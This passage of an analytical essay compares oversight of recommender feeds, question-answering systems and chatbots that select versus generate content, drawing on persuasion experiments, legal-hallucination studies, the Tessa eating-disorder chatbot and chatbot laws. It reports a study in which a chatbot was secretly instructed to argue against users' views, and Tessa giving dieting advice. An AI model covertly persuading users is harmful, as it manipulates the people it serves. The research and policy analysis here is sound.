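Feed experiments have also produced conflicting results on polarization, in the sense of how much people dislike the other party. Turning X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on it. But Gauthier and colleagues report that dislike of the other party did change when Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down within the algorithmic feed. One likely reason for the difference is that switching feeds changes many things at once. X's algorithm showed more posts from activists but also more entertainment, and it cut news organizations' share of the feed from 27% to 11%. The effects of these changes may partly cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of one kind of post.

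*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms in a large field experiment, four of them designed to reduce polarization. According to its title, the reduction came "without sacrificing engagement", which would be welcome to platforms worried about losing engagement.

An experiment's results can also depend on when it was run, because companies can change their algorithms without telling researchers, and the news changes too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months studied, although turning off a real algorithm usually lowers engagement. A result from the summer of 2023 may therefore not describe X today.

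All of these experiments compare people on the same platform, where everyone reads posts by writers who already know what the algorithm rewards. If ranking has made the whole platform angrier, both groups are affected, and comparing them will not show the change.

The evidence is strong enough to reject premise 4 as a general guarantee, though it doesn't show that every feed does serious harm. It also suggests that oversight could help by comparing what a system shows with what it could have shown. Approving posts one at a time would not have revealed that X's algorithm favoured conservative activists, since there is nothing wrong with showing someone a post by an activist. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), AI agents make this comparison by operating accounts that browse both of X's feeds and recording how often each type of content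 appears. EU law also requires the largest platforms to assess such risks themselves.

### Persuasion by generated text

None of this would justify overseeing recommenders as closely as chatbots if generated text were far more influential than recommendations. Generated text is very persuasive in some settings. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

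In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary people moved ratings by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had three weeks to prepare.

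In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by about 21.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims seemed about equally persuasive.

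This matters for the distinction between selecting and generating because supplying 37 claims quickly does not obviously require new sentences. Software that picked from a large bank of approved arguments could send many facts too. It would answer objections less smoothly, so it would probably persuade less well, but nobody has shown that the loss would be large. Approval would at least keep out false claims, which is an advantage if readers can't spot them.

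When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to discuss a political topic, which people rarely do with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

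The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would have shifted the result by 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot had few openings to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more of its arguments but were no more persuaded.

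Although the persuasion was subtle, people in the first group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

### What the two kinds of evidence allow

Three of these results are in the same units, so it is tempting to line them up.

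| Exposure | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks with X's algorithm turned on | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Eight weeks of secret arguments from a chatbot | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

On these numbers, X's feed had more than three times the effect of the secretive chatbot, but the intervals overlap and the studies differ in almost every other respect. The chatbot argued against each user's opinion on one policy. The feed affected opinions on many subjects, but only among the minority who had previously used the chronological feed, and mostly among those who were already receptive. For everyone else, the comparable effect of turning the algorithm off was close to zero.

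The open conversation has the largest effect partly because the survey followed immediately. If the effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues observed, about 0.05 would remain after ten months. Nobody knows how much of X's effect would remain, though people who keep following the activists will keep seeing their posts.

The studies do indicate that a feed has far more chances than a chatbot to put a subject in front of people. About half the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political, while the chatbot could raise its subject in one conversation out of 30. A recommender chooses the subject, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to what the user chooses. Generated text can still be very persuasive once a conversation is under way.

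A direct comparison would require a new experiment. Researchers could give one group a system that picks from several hundred human-written arguments and another group a system that writes its own, on the same topic and for the same amount of time. They could follow up some months later to see how much of each effect had lasted. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence does not support the idea that a system needs little oversight merely because it chooses among things people wrote.

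### When the feed makes its own videos

Ranking has always influenced what people produce. A comedian who sees that her rants get ten times as many views as her songs will probably write more rants. But writing them takes days or weeks, and she may decide to keep singing instead.

AI makes this loop much faster. In September 2025, OpenAI released a video model, Sora 2, and an app for making and sharing clips. By October, Meta had a feed of AI-made video called Vibes. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) compared it to TikTok with bots in place of nearly everyone involved. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. In *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, Constantin (2026) dates the shutdown to March and attributes it to the computing power Sora used. OpenAI's chief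 executive had earlier got hooked on TikTok while researching it for Sora, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

In feeds like these, a person typically types a request and sees the clip before sharing it. A recommender could also make clips itself for each viewer. It would then be a generating system, and no one, not even an uploader, would see its clips before viewers did.

Such a system could also do better than the best item in a fixed pool, which is the limit for a system that only chooses from that pool. Suppose a model makes 100 variations on an average clip, and the standard deviation of their engagement is half that of ordinary clips. The best of the 100 would be about 2.5 of these smaller standard deviations above the original, or 1.25 ordinary ones. If the model then makes 100 variations on each round's winner, after ten rounds and 1,000 clips the best clip's engagement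 would be 12.5 ordinary standard deviations above average. Choosing the best of 1,000 ready-made clips would gain only 3.2.

If the weak correlation of −0.2 between engagement and benefit still held at that extreme, the final clip would be 2.5 standard deviations worse for the viewer than an average one. Real gains would be smaller, because viewers get bored, the measurements are noisy and a day has only 24 hours. But the software could keep improving on its own best clip, which it can't do when it depends on the comedian for new ones.

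A company could slow this down by keeping engagement data away from the model that makes the clips. That would only partly work in a feed like Sora's, because the users who write the prompts could still see which clips had done well and ask for similar ones.

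## Retrieval and generation in systems that answer questions

A generated video clip may waste a viewer's time, but a generated answer can be false, and the person who asked may act on it. If generation ever deserves stricter oversight than selection, it should be in systems that answer questions. How much a reviewer can check beforehand depends on how much of the answer exists before anyone asks the question. Five designs cover most of the range.

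| Design | Where the answer comes from | What reviewers can check in advance | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted reply | People write the replies and the rules for sending them | Every reply and every rule | Questions the writers didn't foresee |
| Vetted reply set | A trained model picks from approved replies | Every reply, but only a sample of the model's choices | A good reply to the wrong question |
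| Verbatim quotation | Software finds a passage and shows it unchanged | The documents | The wrong passage, missing context, an outdated source |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | A language model writes an answer from passages the system has looked up | The documents and a sample of answers | All the errors of quotation, plus claims the passages don't support |
| Free generation | A language model writes from what it learned in training | A sample of answers | Any false claim, including invented sources |

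A patient who takes apixaban, one of the blood thinners on Utah's list, might ask what would help her sore back. A script might respond to the word "back" with a paragraph recommending ibuprofen, which is good advice for most people but risky for her. A model that chooses from vetted replies could send the same paragraph. Software that quotes documents could show her a true sentence about back pain from the ibuprofen leaflet. A system that writes from retrieved documents might find the leaflets for both drugs and warn her about bleeding, or it might give a dose that appears in neither. A model that writes without retrieved documents could also give the right warning, but she would have no document to check it against.

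Quoting from an approved document is less safe than it looks, because approving a document is different from approving each of its sentences alone. An editor who approves a medical handbook reads each sentence in context, but a patient using the system may see only one sentence.

### Google's Smart Reply

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google email feature that suggested three short replies to a message, any of which the user could send with one tap. It was an early use of a vetted reply set, and it reached millions of people.

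Google already had a model, trained on real emails, that could write replies word by word. But the most likely reply was not always a good one, because people write things like "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Blocking swear words and misspellings would have caught only the simplest problems. The team therefore restricted the model to a list of good replies.

The list began as a few million of the most common sentences in anonymized emails. Software simplified each one so that different ways of giving thanks for an update counted as the same reply. People then defined about 100 groups by meaning, such as thanks or apologies, and supplied three to five examples for most of them. An algorithm added sentences with similar wording to these groups and searched the rest for new groups. Finally, human raters judged whether the top sentences in each group belonged there.

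The model still built each reply one word at a time, but it could choose only words that led to a sentence on the list. Each day it suggested about 12,900 different replies with 376 different meanings.

The raters had checked whether a sentence meant "thanks", not whether it suited a particular email. Google's engineers couldn't read people's mail to check this, because privacy rules limited them to aggregate statistics. The model was also strongly biased toward agreeing. When someone asked, "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten highest-scoring replies were all acceptances, after an adjustment that penalized vague replies. If the top suggestions included a yes but no refusal, Google's system replaced the third suggestion with a refusal. A separate filter withheld suggestions from messages that needed a longer answer or touched on sensitive topics, and let through about 11% of messages.

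The list kept rude replies out, but the user prevented most of the other mistakes by reading a suggestion before sending it. "I can do Tuesday" is harmless as a suggestion, but if the software sent it automatically, it might commit the user to a day when they aren't free.

### What changed in Tessa

A vetted list of replies protects people only while the software uses only those replies. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. According to Futurism, university researchers had built Tessa as a closed system with set replies because a wrong word can hurt someone at risk of self-harm.

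Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to recommend that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

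The software had changed since the researchers tested it. In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar News, printed in *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both sides nonetheless accept that Tessa could now write new answers.

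Tessa is therefore a fair example of the danger of generation, but a poor example of a closed menu failing. There had been an earlier complaint, however, about a reply in October 2022 that told the head of another eating disorders charity to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said the reply was prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, someone had put a harmful reply on the menu, though the same sentence would be unremarkable in an app for the general public.

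That snack advice quickly disappeared after the complaint. Rauws said Cass also immediately dealt with an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, but Maxwell received her dieting tips a few months later.

If every reply is supposed to come from a list, a program can compare each outgoing message with the list and raise an alarm when it finds no match. This simple check would have exposed Tessa's upgrade at the first generated answer, but no such check exists for a system that is meant to write new sentences.

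### How often answers are false

Researchers call a false or unsupported statement by a language model a *hallucination*. Legal research is a good place to count hallucinations because lawyers can look up the cited cases. In one early study of models working from memory, GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of legal questions and Llama 2 on 88%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

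Later models still make many such errors on hard material. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 got 34.7% of its references to laws and precedents wrong when it had neither examples nor the text of the law. The error rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws. Every model made fewer errors when it received the text of the relevant law, and supplying relevant text is the idea behind retrieval.

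Some companies claimed in their advertising that retrieval almost eliminated hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools in 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no source.

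| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

Without retrieval, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, so retrieval helped. But vetting the documents made Ask Practical Law AI less useful without making its answers reliable. The tool drew only on articles by the company's lawyers, the most carefully vetted collection of the three. It failed to give a complete answer to most questions, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

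These figures are old, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that both companies have since released new products, CoCounsel and Protégé. But in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), though one brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports the newest measurements. It tested eight systems, each pairing one of four language models with a search method that matched either words or meaning, on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. GPT-5 with word matching did best overall, with unsupported claims in 20% of its answers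 on data protection and 8% on the civil code.

Long answers explain much of the gap between a low error rate per claim and a high one per answer. On data protection, GPT-5 with word matching made an average of 17.9 claims per answer, and only 1.5% of its claims lacked support. If errors fell at random, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues observed. Any single claim is probably supported, but a user who relies on a whole answer has a one-in-five chance of relying on at least one that isn't.

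The exact rates are uncertain. The same system's rate on the civil code rose from 8% to 34% on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, and GPT-4 with meaning-based search did best on those questions. A stricter measure counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should never exceed the broader one, but for GPT-5 on the original civil code questions it was twice as high. The two measures probably use different checking methods. The results are better evidence for a broad range of rates than for a ranking of systems.

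### What searching the web fixes

Invented sources are the best-known kind of hallucination, and retrieval is good at preventing them. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-up questions, and told them to cite sources for factual claims. An automatic checker looked up and read each source. A claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. The table gives failure rates with and without web search.

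| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5, memory | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four subjects | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research: problem with the source itself | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Research: source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

With search, both models cited far fewer nonexistent papers. But more than half of GPT-5.2's claims about research still lacked support in the source it cited, and search did not help it with legal cases. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper about a set of test questions but added that they covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper says the answers should not change over time.

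The questions were hard by design, and the models couldn't open many of the papers they found because the files were PDFs. Both models are also about a year old. Within each family, larger and newer models generally made fewer errors, so current models would probably do better.

A real source with a false description may be more dangerous than an invented one. A lawyer who looks up an invented case discovers in a minute that it doesn't exist, but if the case is real, she may have to read the whole judgment to discover that the description is wrong.

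### What retrieval doesn't prevent

Magesh and colleagues also compared each tool's retrieved documents with its answers to find the causes of its hallucinations. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. The columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
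| The search found poor sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor search often returns the wrong passage. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated term.

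A passage can also mislead when it is separated from its context. A US court noted that the company behind the online game Second Life had announced it would recognize players' full intellectual property rights. Westlaw's tool reported that the court itself had recognized those rights. Software that quoted the passage without attributing the announcement to the company could give readers the same false impression.

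Omission can be just as serious. Asked about gun purchases by people under domestic violence restraining orders, Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law could prohibit them in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. Its source described a federal ban on possessing guns, but the answer left out the next part, which explained that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had struck the ban down. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the same answer was wrong in April but broadly right by July.

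Reviewers find omissions harder to catch than false claims, because they can check a claim by reading the passage it cites but must read the rest of the source to find what is missing. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore focuses on showing reviewers what a summary of testimony has left out, as well as what it has wrongly added.

Finally, the source itself may be bad. Lexis+ AI described a California rule about searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated rules from overruled cases without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that a safety feature hid citations that Westlaw had flagged as bad law but left the sentences based on them, which would have removed the reader's best clue that something was wrong.

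These figures give a rough estimate of how much quotation would help. If it prevented every hallucination that involved bad reasoning, 72% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations would remain, as would 39% of Westlaw's and 51% of Practical Law's. The tools would then hallucinate on about 12%, 13% and 9% of all questions, respectively. The three differ greatly in how often bad reasoning occurred, but they would still have a similar problem finding the right source. Quotation would at least show the lawyer the source's own words, and she might then notice that they didn't answer her question.

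*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source should not only exist but also support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of a case. This standard is also sensible for quotations and prewritten replies, since both can accurately copy a rule that no longer applies.

### The cost of refusing to generate

Questions that rest on a mistake are hard to answer by quoting. Das and colleagues give the example of a question about how EU data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but there may be no passage that says so. Many of their systems accepted the false assumption, though a system that writes its own answer can in principle correct it. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI detected that one question relied on an outdated reading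 of a statute and cited the amended version.

The alternative to a generated answer may also be worse. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* describes a test in which three legal AI tools and ChatGPT all scored higher than lawyers on legal research. The largest legal research companies did not take part, so the result is weak evidence about their products. But a firm that banned generated answers because of their error rate would also need to know how often its lawyers make errors.

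In mental health, the alternative to a chatbot is often no treatment. *Therabot*, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, had the first clinical trial of its kind in 2025. The trial enrolled adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. It assigned 106 to the chatbot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, Psychiatric News reports in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Participants said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

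Scripted chatbots can help too. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* describes a 2021 study of more than 700 volunteers in which the original, scripted Tessa appeared to reduce the onset and symptoms of eating disorders in the short term.

Nobody compared the two chatbots directly. Tessa's study was about preventing eating disorders, while Therabot's covered three conditions and measured improvement against a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. The trials therefore can't show whether generation made Therabot more effective. The best argument that it might have is that earlier treatment software has had trouble keeping patients engaged, as Fierce Healthcare notes in *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. Patients may well stop opening an app that keeps giving them the same paragraph.

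Therabot also had a lot of human help. Its developers spent over 100,000 hours on it and trained it on dialogues that experts selected. C4TBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions for 106 users, or about one for every four. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 users would need around 2,600. The trial is evidence for a generative chatbot that staff monitor, so it can't support removing the staff.

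Only the 13 corrections concerned what Therabot had written. The 15 safety interventions concerned the user, and a user with suicidal thoughts needs help just as urgently when a chatbot's replies are all prewritten.

### Which oversight tasks change

Checking an answer's claims changes most between designs, because each generated answer needs a new check. For *HalluHard*, two people needed around ten hours to check some 120 claims about research papers, or about five minutes a claim. At that rate, checking an answer with 18 claims would take an hour and a half, longer than most people would spend finding the answer themselves.

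Software can do some of this checking, but less reliably as the design becomes more open. It can confirm with certainty that a reply is on a list or that a quotation matches its source. Deciding whether a source supports a newly written claim takes judgement. Fan and colleagues' checker agreed with people on 88% of such decisions, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. A company that uses retrieval-augmented generation therefore has good reason to spend more on checking claims than one that sends prewritten replies. A company that uses free generation must first find evidence to check the claims against.

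Other tasks stay much the same. Somebody has to test whether answers fit the questions people ask, because an accurate paragraph about ibuprofen can still harm a patient who takes apixaban. Prewritten replies, like source documents, go out of date when the law or medical advice changes. A supplier can also replace the software after experts have finished their review, as happened to NEDA.

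## How laws draw the line

Since May 2025, Utah has had special duties for mental health chatbots that write their own replies, but not for tools that only send prewritten ones. A supplier that upgraded a scripted mental health chatbot there to write its own replies, as Cass upgraded Tessa, would now bring it under those duties. Several other laws also treat generation more strictly, while some place the heavier duty on software that selects.

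### Scripted therapy in Utah

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person might have with a licensed therapist, if they appear to offer therapy or help with a mental health condition. Under its definition, generative AI must produce "non-scripted outputs" similar to a human's, "with limited or no human oversight". A tool is exempt if it only provides scripted output, such as a guided meditation, or only connects people with a human therapist.

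The supplier of such a chatbot must make it disclose that it is AI before the first use, after any seven-day gap in use, and whenever a user asks. With a few exceptions, the supplier may not sell or share identifiable health information. It may not sell or share what users type, or use it to choose which products to advertise to them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

The statute gives no reason for exempting scripted tools. The most likely reason is premise 1, that someone could have read the meditation before a user heard it. That would be a reason for lighter checks on what a tool tells people, but none of these duties involves checking its advice. Someone who types "I haven't slept since my brother died" has the same interest in privacy whether the reply is new or prewritten. A scripted app could use that sentence to pick an advertisement for sleeping pills, and this chapter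 of the law would not prevent it. The exemption makes more sense for the duty to disclose, since few people would mistake a recorded meditation for a live therapist.

A trained model that picks from a list of approved replies is harder to classify. Its output is probably "scripted", because people wrote every reply, even though nobody wrote the rule that matches replies to messages.

Because of the phrase about human oversight, a service arguably doesn't use generative AI as Utah defines it if a nurse reads and corrects every draft before a patient sees it. This is sensible, because the duties then depend partly on whether people check the output and not only on how software produces it. But the law doesn't define "limited" oversight, so a clinic whose nurse reads one draft in ten can't be sure whether it has to comply.

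### "Not fully predetermined"

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, draws a similar line for chatbots of every kind. The bill would restrict minors' use of AI companions and create offences for companies whose chatbots engage minors in sexual content or push them toward self-harm. Senators rewrote it considerably between October 2025 and May 2026.

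| | October 2025 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot produces | "new expressive content or responses not fully predetermined by the developer or operator" | "responses that are not fully predetermined" |
| Who must have an account and prove their age | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| When a chatbot must disclose that it isn't human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
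| What an AI companion is | A chatbot with human-like responses, designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, through affection, emotional disclosures or a persistent character |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

To count as a chatbot under either text, software must also accept open-ended input and adapt its output to it. Both texts exclude software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't respond outside a narrow purpose.

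The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The committee reported the amended text to the full Senate on 11 May. In September the United States still had no federal law governing AI systems, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

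According to the bill's findings, it is needed because companions can show children sexual material, manipulate their emotions and expose them to grooming, addiction and self-harm. But a prewritten companion could do some of this too. Suppose a dating game has a character who tells a lonely 14-year-old every evening, "You're the only one who understands me." If the studio wrote every line and fixed when each one appears, the game isn't a chatbot under the bill, so it can't be an AI companion either. The exemption is still partly defensible, because a parent or regulator could read the whole script, and the character couldn't go beyond it to discuss other subjects the child raised.

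"Predetermined" is also ambiguous. The doctors at the first clinic fixed the wording of their 200 replies, but not the selection rule. If "responses" means the texts, the bill doesn't cover the clinic's software. If it means the reply a particular patient receives, using a trained model to choose that reply might bring the software under the bill. The narrow-purpose exclusion would probably exempt the clinic anyway, but a general advice service with a few thousand approved replies might not qualify for it.

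The opposite problem arises with language models. Engineers can run a model without randomness, so the same message always gets the same reply. In that sense the developer has determined every response, although nobody has read most of them. The bill is surely not meant to exempt such a model. "Not examined in advance by a person" would express the idea better.

The digital rights group EFF objected that the 2025 definition could cover Google's search summaries, research tools such as Perplexity and almost any other software that answers questions. A teenager might then have had to prove her age to ask a search engine about photosynthesis, and overcautious companies might have blocked her altogether, even though the explicit ban on minors applied only to companions.

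The 2026 text addresses much of this by tying the age check to whether a chatbot simulates a relationship. The definition of a chatbot still depends on generation, but for most chatbots the routine duties are now to disclose that they are AI, not to pose as licensed professionals, and to tell users to consult one for medical, legal, financial or psychological advice. A rough line is better suited to these duties, because showing an unnecessary notice costs a company very little, while checking every user's identity is expensive and intrusive.

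The new line has hard cases as well. EFF points out that customer service systems often recognize frustration and respond with sympathy, and that the revised definition mentions interactions "involving emotional disclosures from the user". A customer might tell an airline's chatbot that she is flying to her father's funeral. A kind reply shouldn't make the chatbot count as a companion, and the requirement that it simulate a relationship or emotional interaction may prevent that. But a company facing a $250,000 penalty might prefer that its chatbot reply coldly.

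### Eleven ways to define a chatbot

State legislators have tried many other definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, with sponsors split almost evenly between the two main parties. Gluck and Fryc's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) sorted the bills into eleven approaches: five for chatbots in general, three for companion chatbots and three for mental health chatbots. The table applies the five general approaches to the two clinics.

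| What the definition depends on | 200 approved replies | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating conversation by any automated means | Probably inside | Inside |
| Simulating conversation with AI, often generative AI | Depends on whether the bill requires generative AI | Inside |
| Responses that nobody predetermined, plus open-ended input | Probably outside | Inside, unless its purpose is narrow enough |
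| Being open to the public, with long lists of exclusions | Probably outside, as a narrow tool | Possibly outside, for the same reason |
| Human-like responses, likely use by minors and at least a million monthly users | Outside, with too few users | Outside, with too few users |

One clinic's system selects replies and the other's generates them, but only the definitions that mention AI or predetermined responses are likely to treat the clinics differently for that reason. The definition with a million-user threshold does not depend on whether a system selects or generates. A national service with 200 approved replies might have enough users to meet that threshold, though the definition would cover it only if it also gave human-like responses and was likely to attract minors.

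Mental health bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana exclude scripted output, as Utah does. An Illinois law instead regulates any use of AI to provide therapy that requires a licensed professional, so a supplier there can't avoid the law simply by showing that its AI picks from a script. Basing the rule on whether the service amounts to therapy seems closer to the purpose of a therapy law.

Exemptions based on a product's purpose can matter more than either kind of definition. Many bills exclude customer service systems and research assistants, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that one chatbot may handle a complaint and then discuss something unrelated. The bills often don't specify whether the exclusion depends on the chatbot's main purpose. According to NPR, technology companies were heavily involved in drafting many state bills, and some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots.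 A system that can write about anything may therefore be subject to fewer requirements than a narrower one if the company describes its purpose in a way that qualifies for an exemption.

### Marks on generated content

One duty in the European Union's AI Act fits generation better. Article 50 requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI produced it. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2026.

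According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, the reason is that people find it increasingly hard to tell generated content from authentic content, which makes misinformation, fraud and impersonation easier. Software that only chooses among existing photographs can't fabricate a picture of a politician taking a bribe. It can still mislead people by showing a real photograph from the wrong year, but marking that photograph as AI-generated would be false.

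An exemption covers systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies. Brightening a holiday photo plainly qualifies. Sharpening a blurred face is harder to classify, because the software may have to invent details that the camera never recorded. The same edit could be harmless in a family album but seriously misleading as evidence of who was at a crime scene.

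Article 50 also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI wrote the text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As in Utah, human review can move generated text out of the stricter category. But the exemption doesn't require the reviewer to check every fact, and an editor who reads only the headline of each article would catch few errors in the rest.

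Marking content as AI-generated doesn't make it safer in other respects. A leaflet that gives a dangerous dose is still dangerous when software can tell that AI wrote it. The duty to mark content is justified because it deals with one problem that generation creates, but it isn't a general reason for closer oversight of everything a generating system does.

### One answer or a list

American rules for medical software put the heavier burden on selection. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, give or support recommendations to a health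 professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that fails any of these conditions may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale.

In 2022 the FDA published guidance on what counts as a recommendation. Software was a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options" (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the agency thought this bias more likely when software gives one answer.

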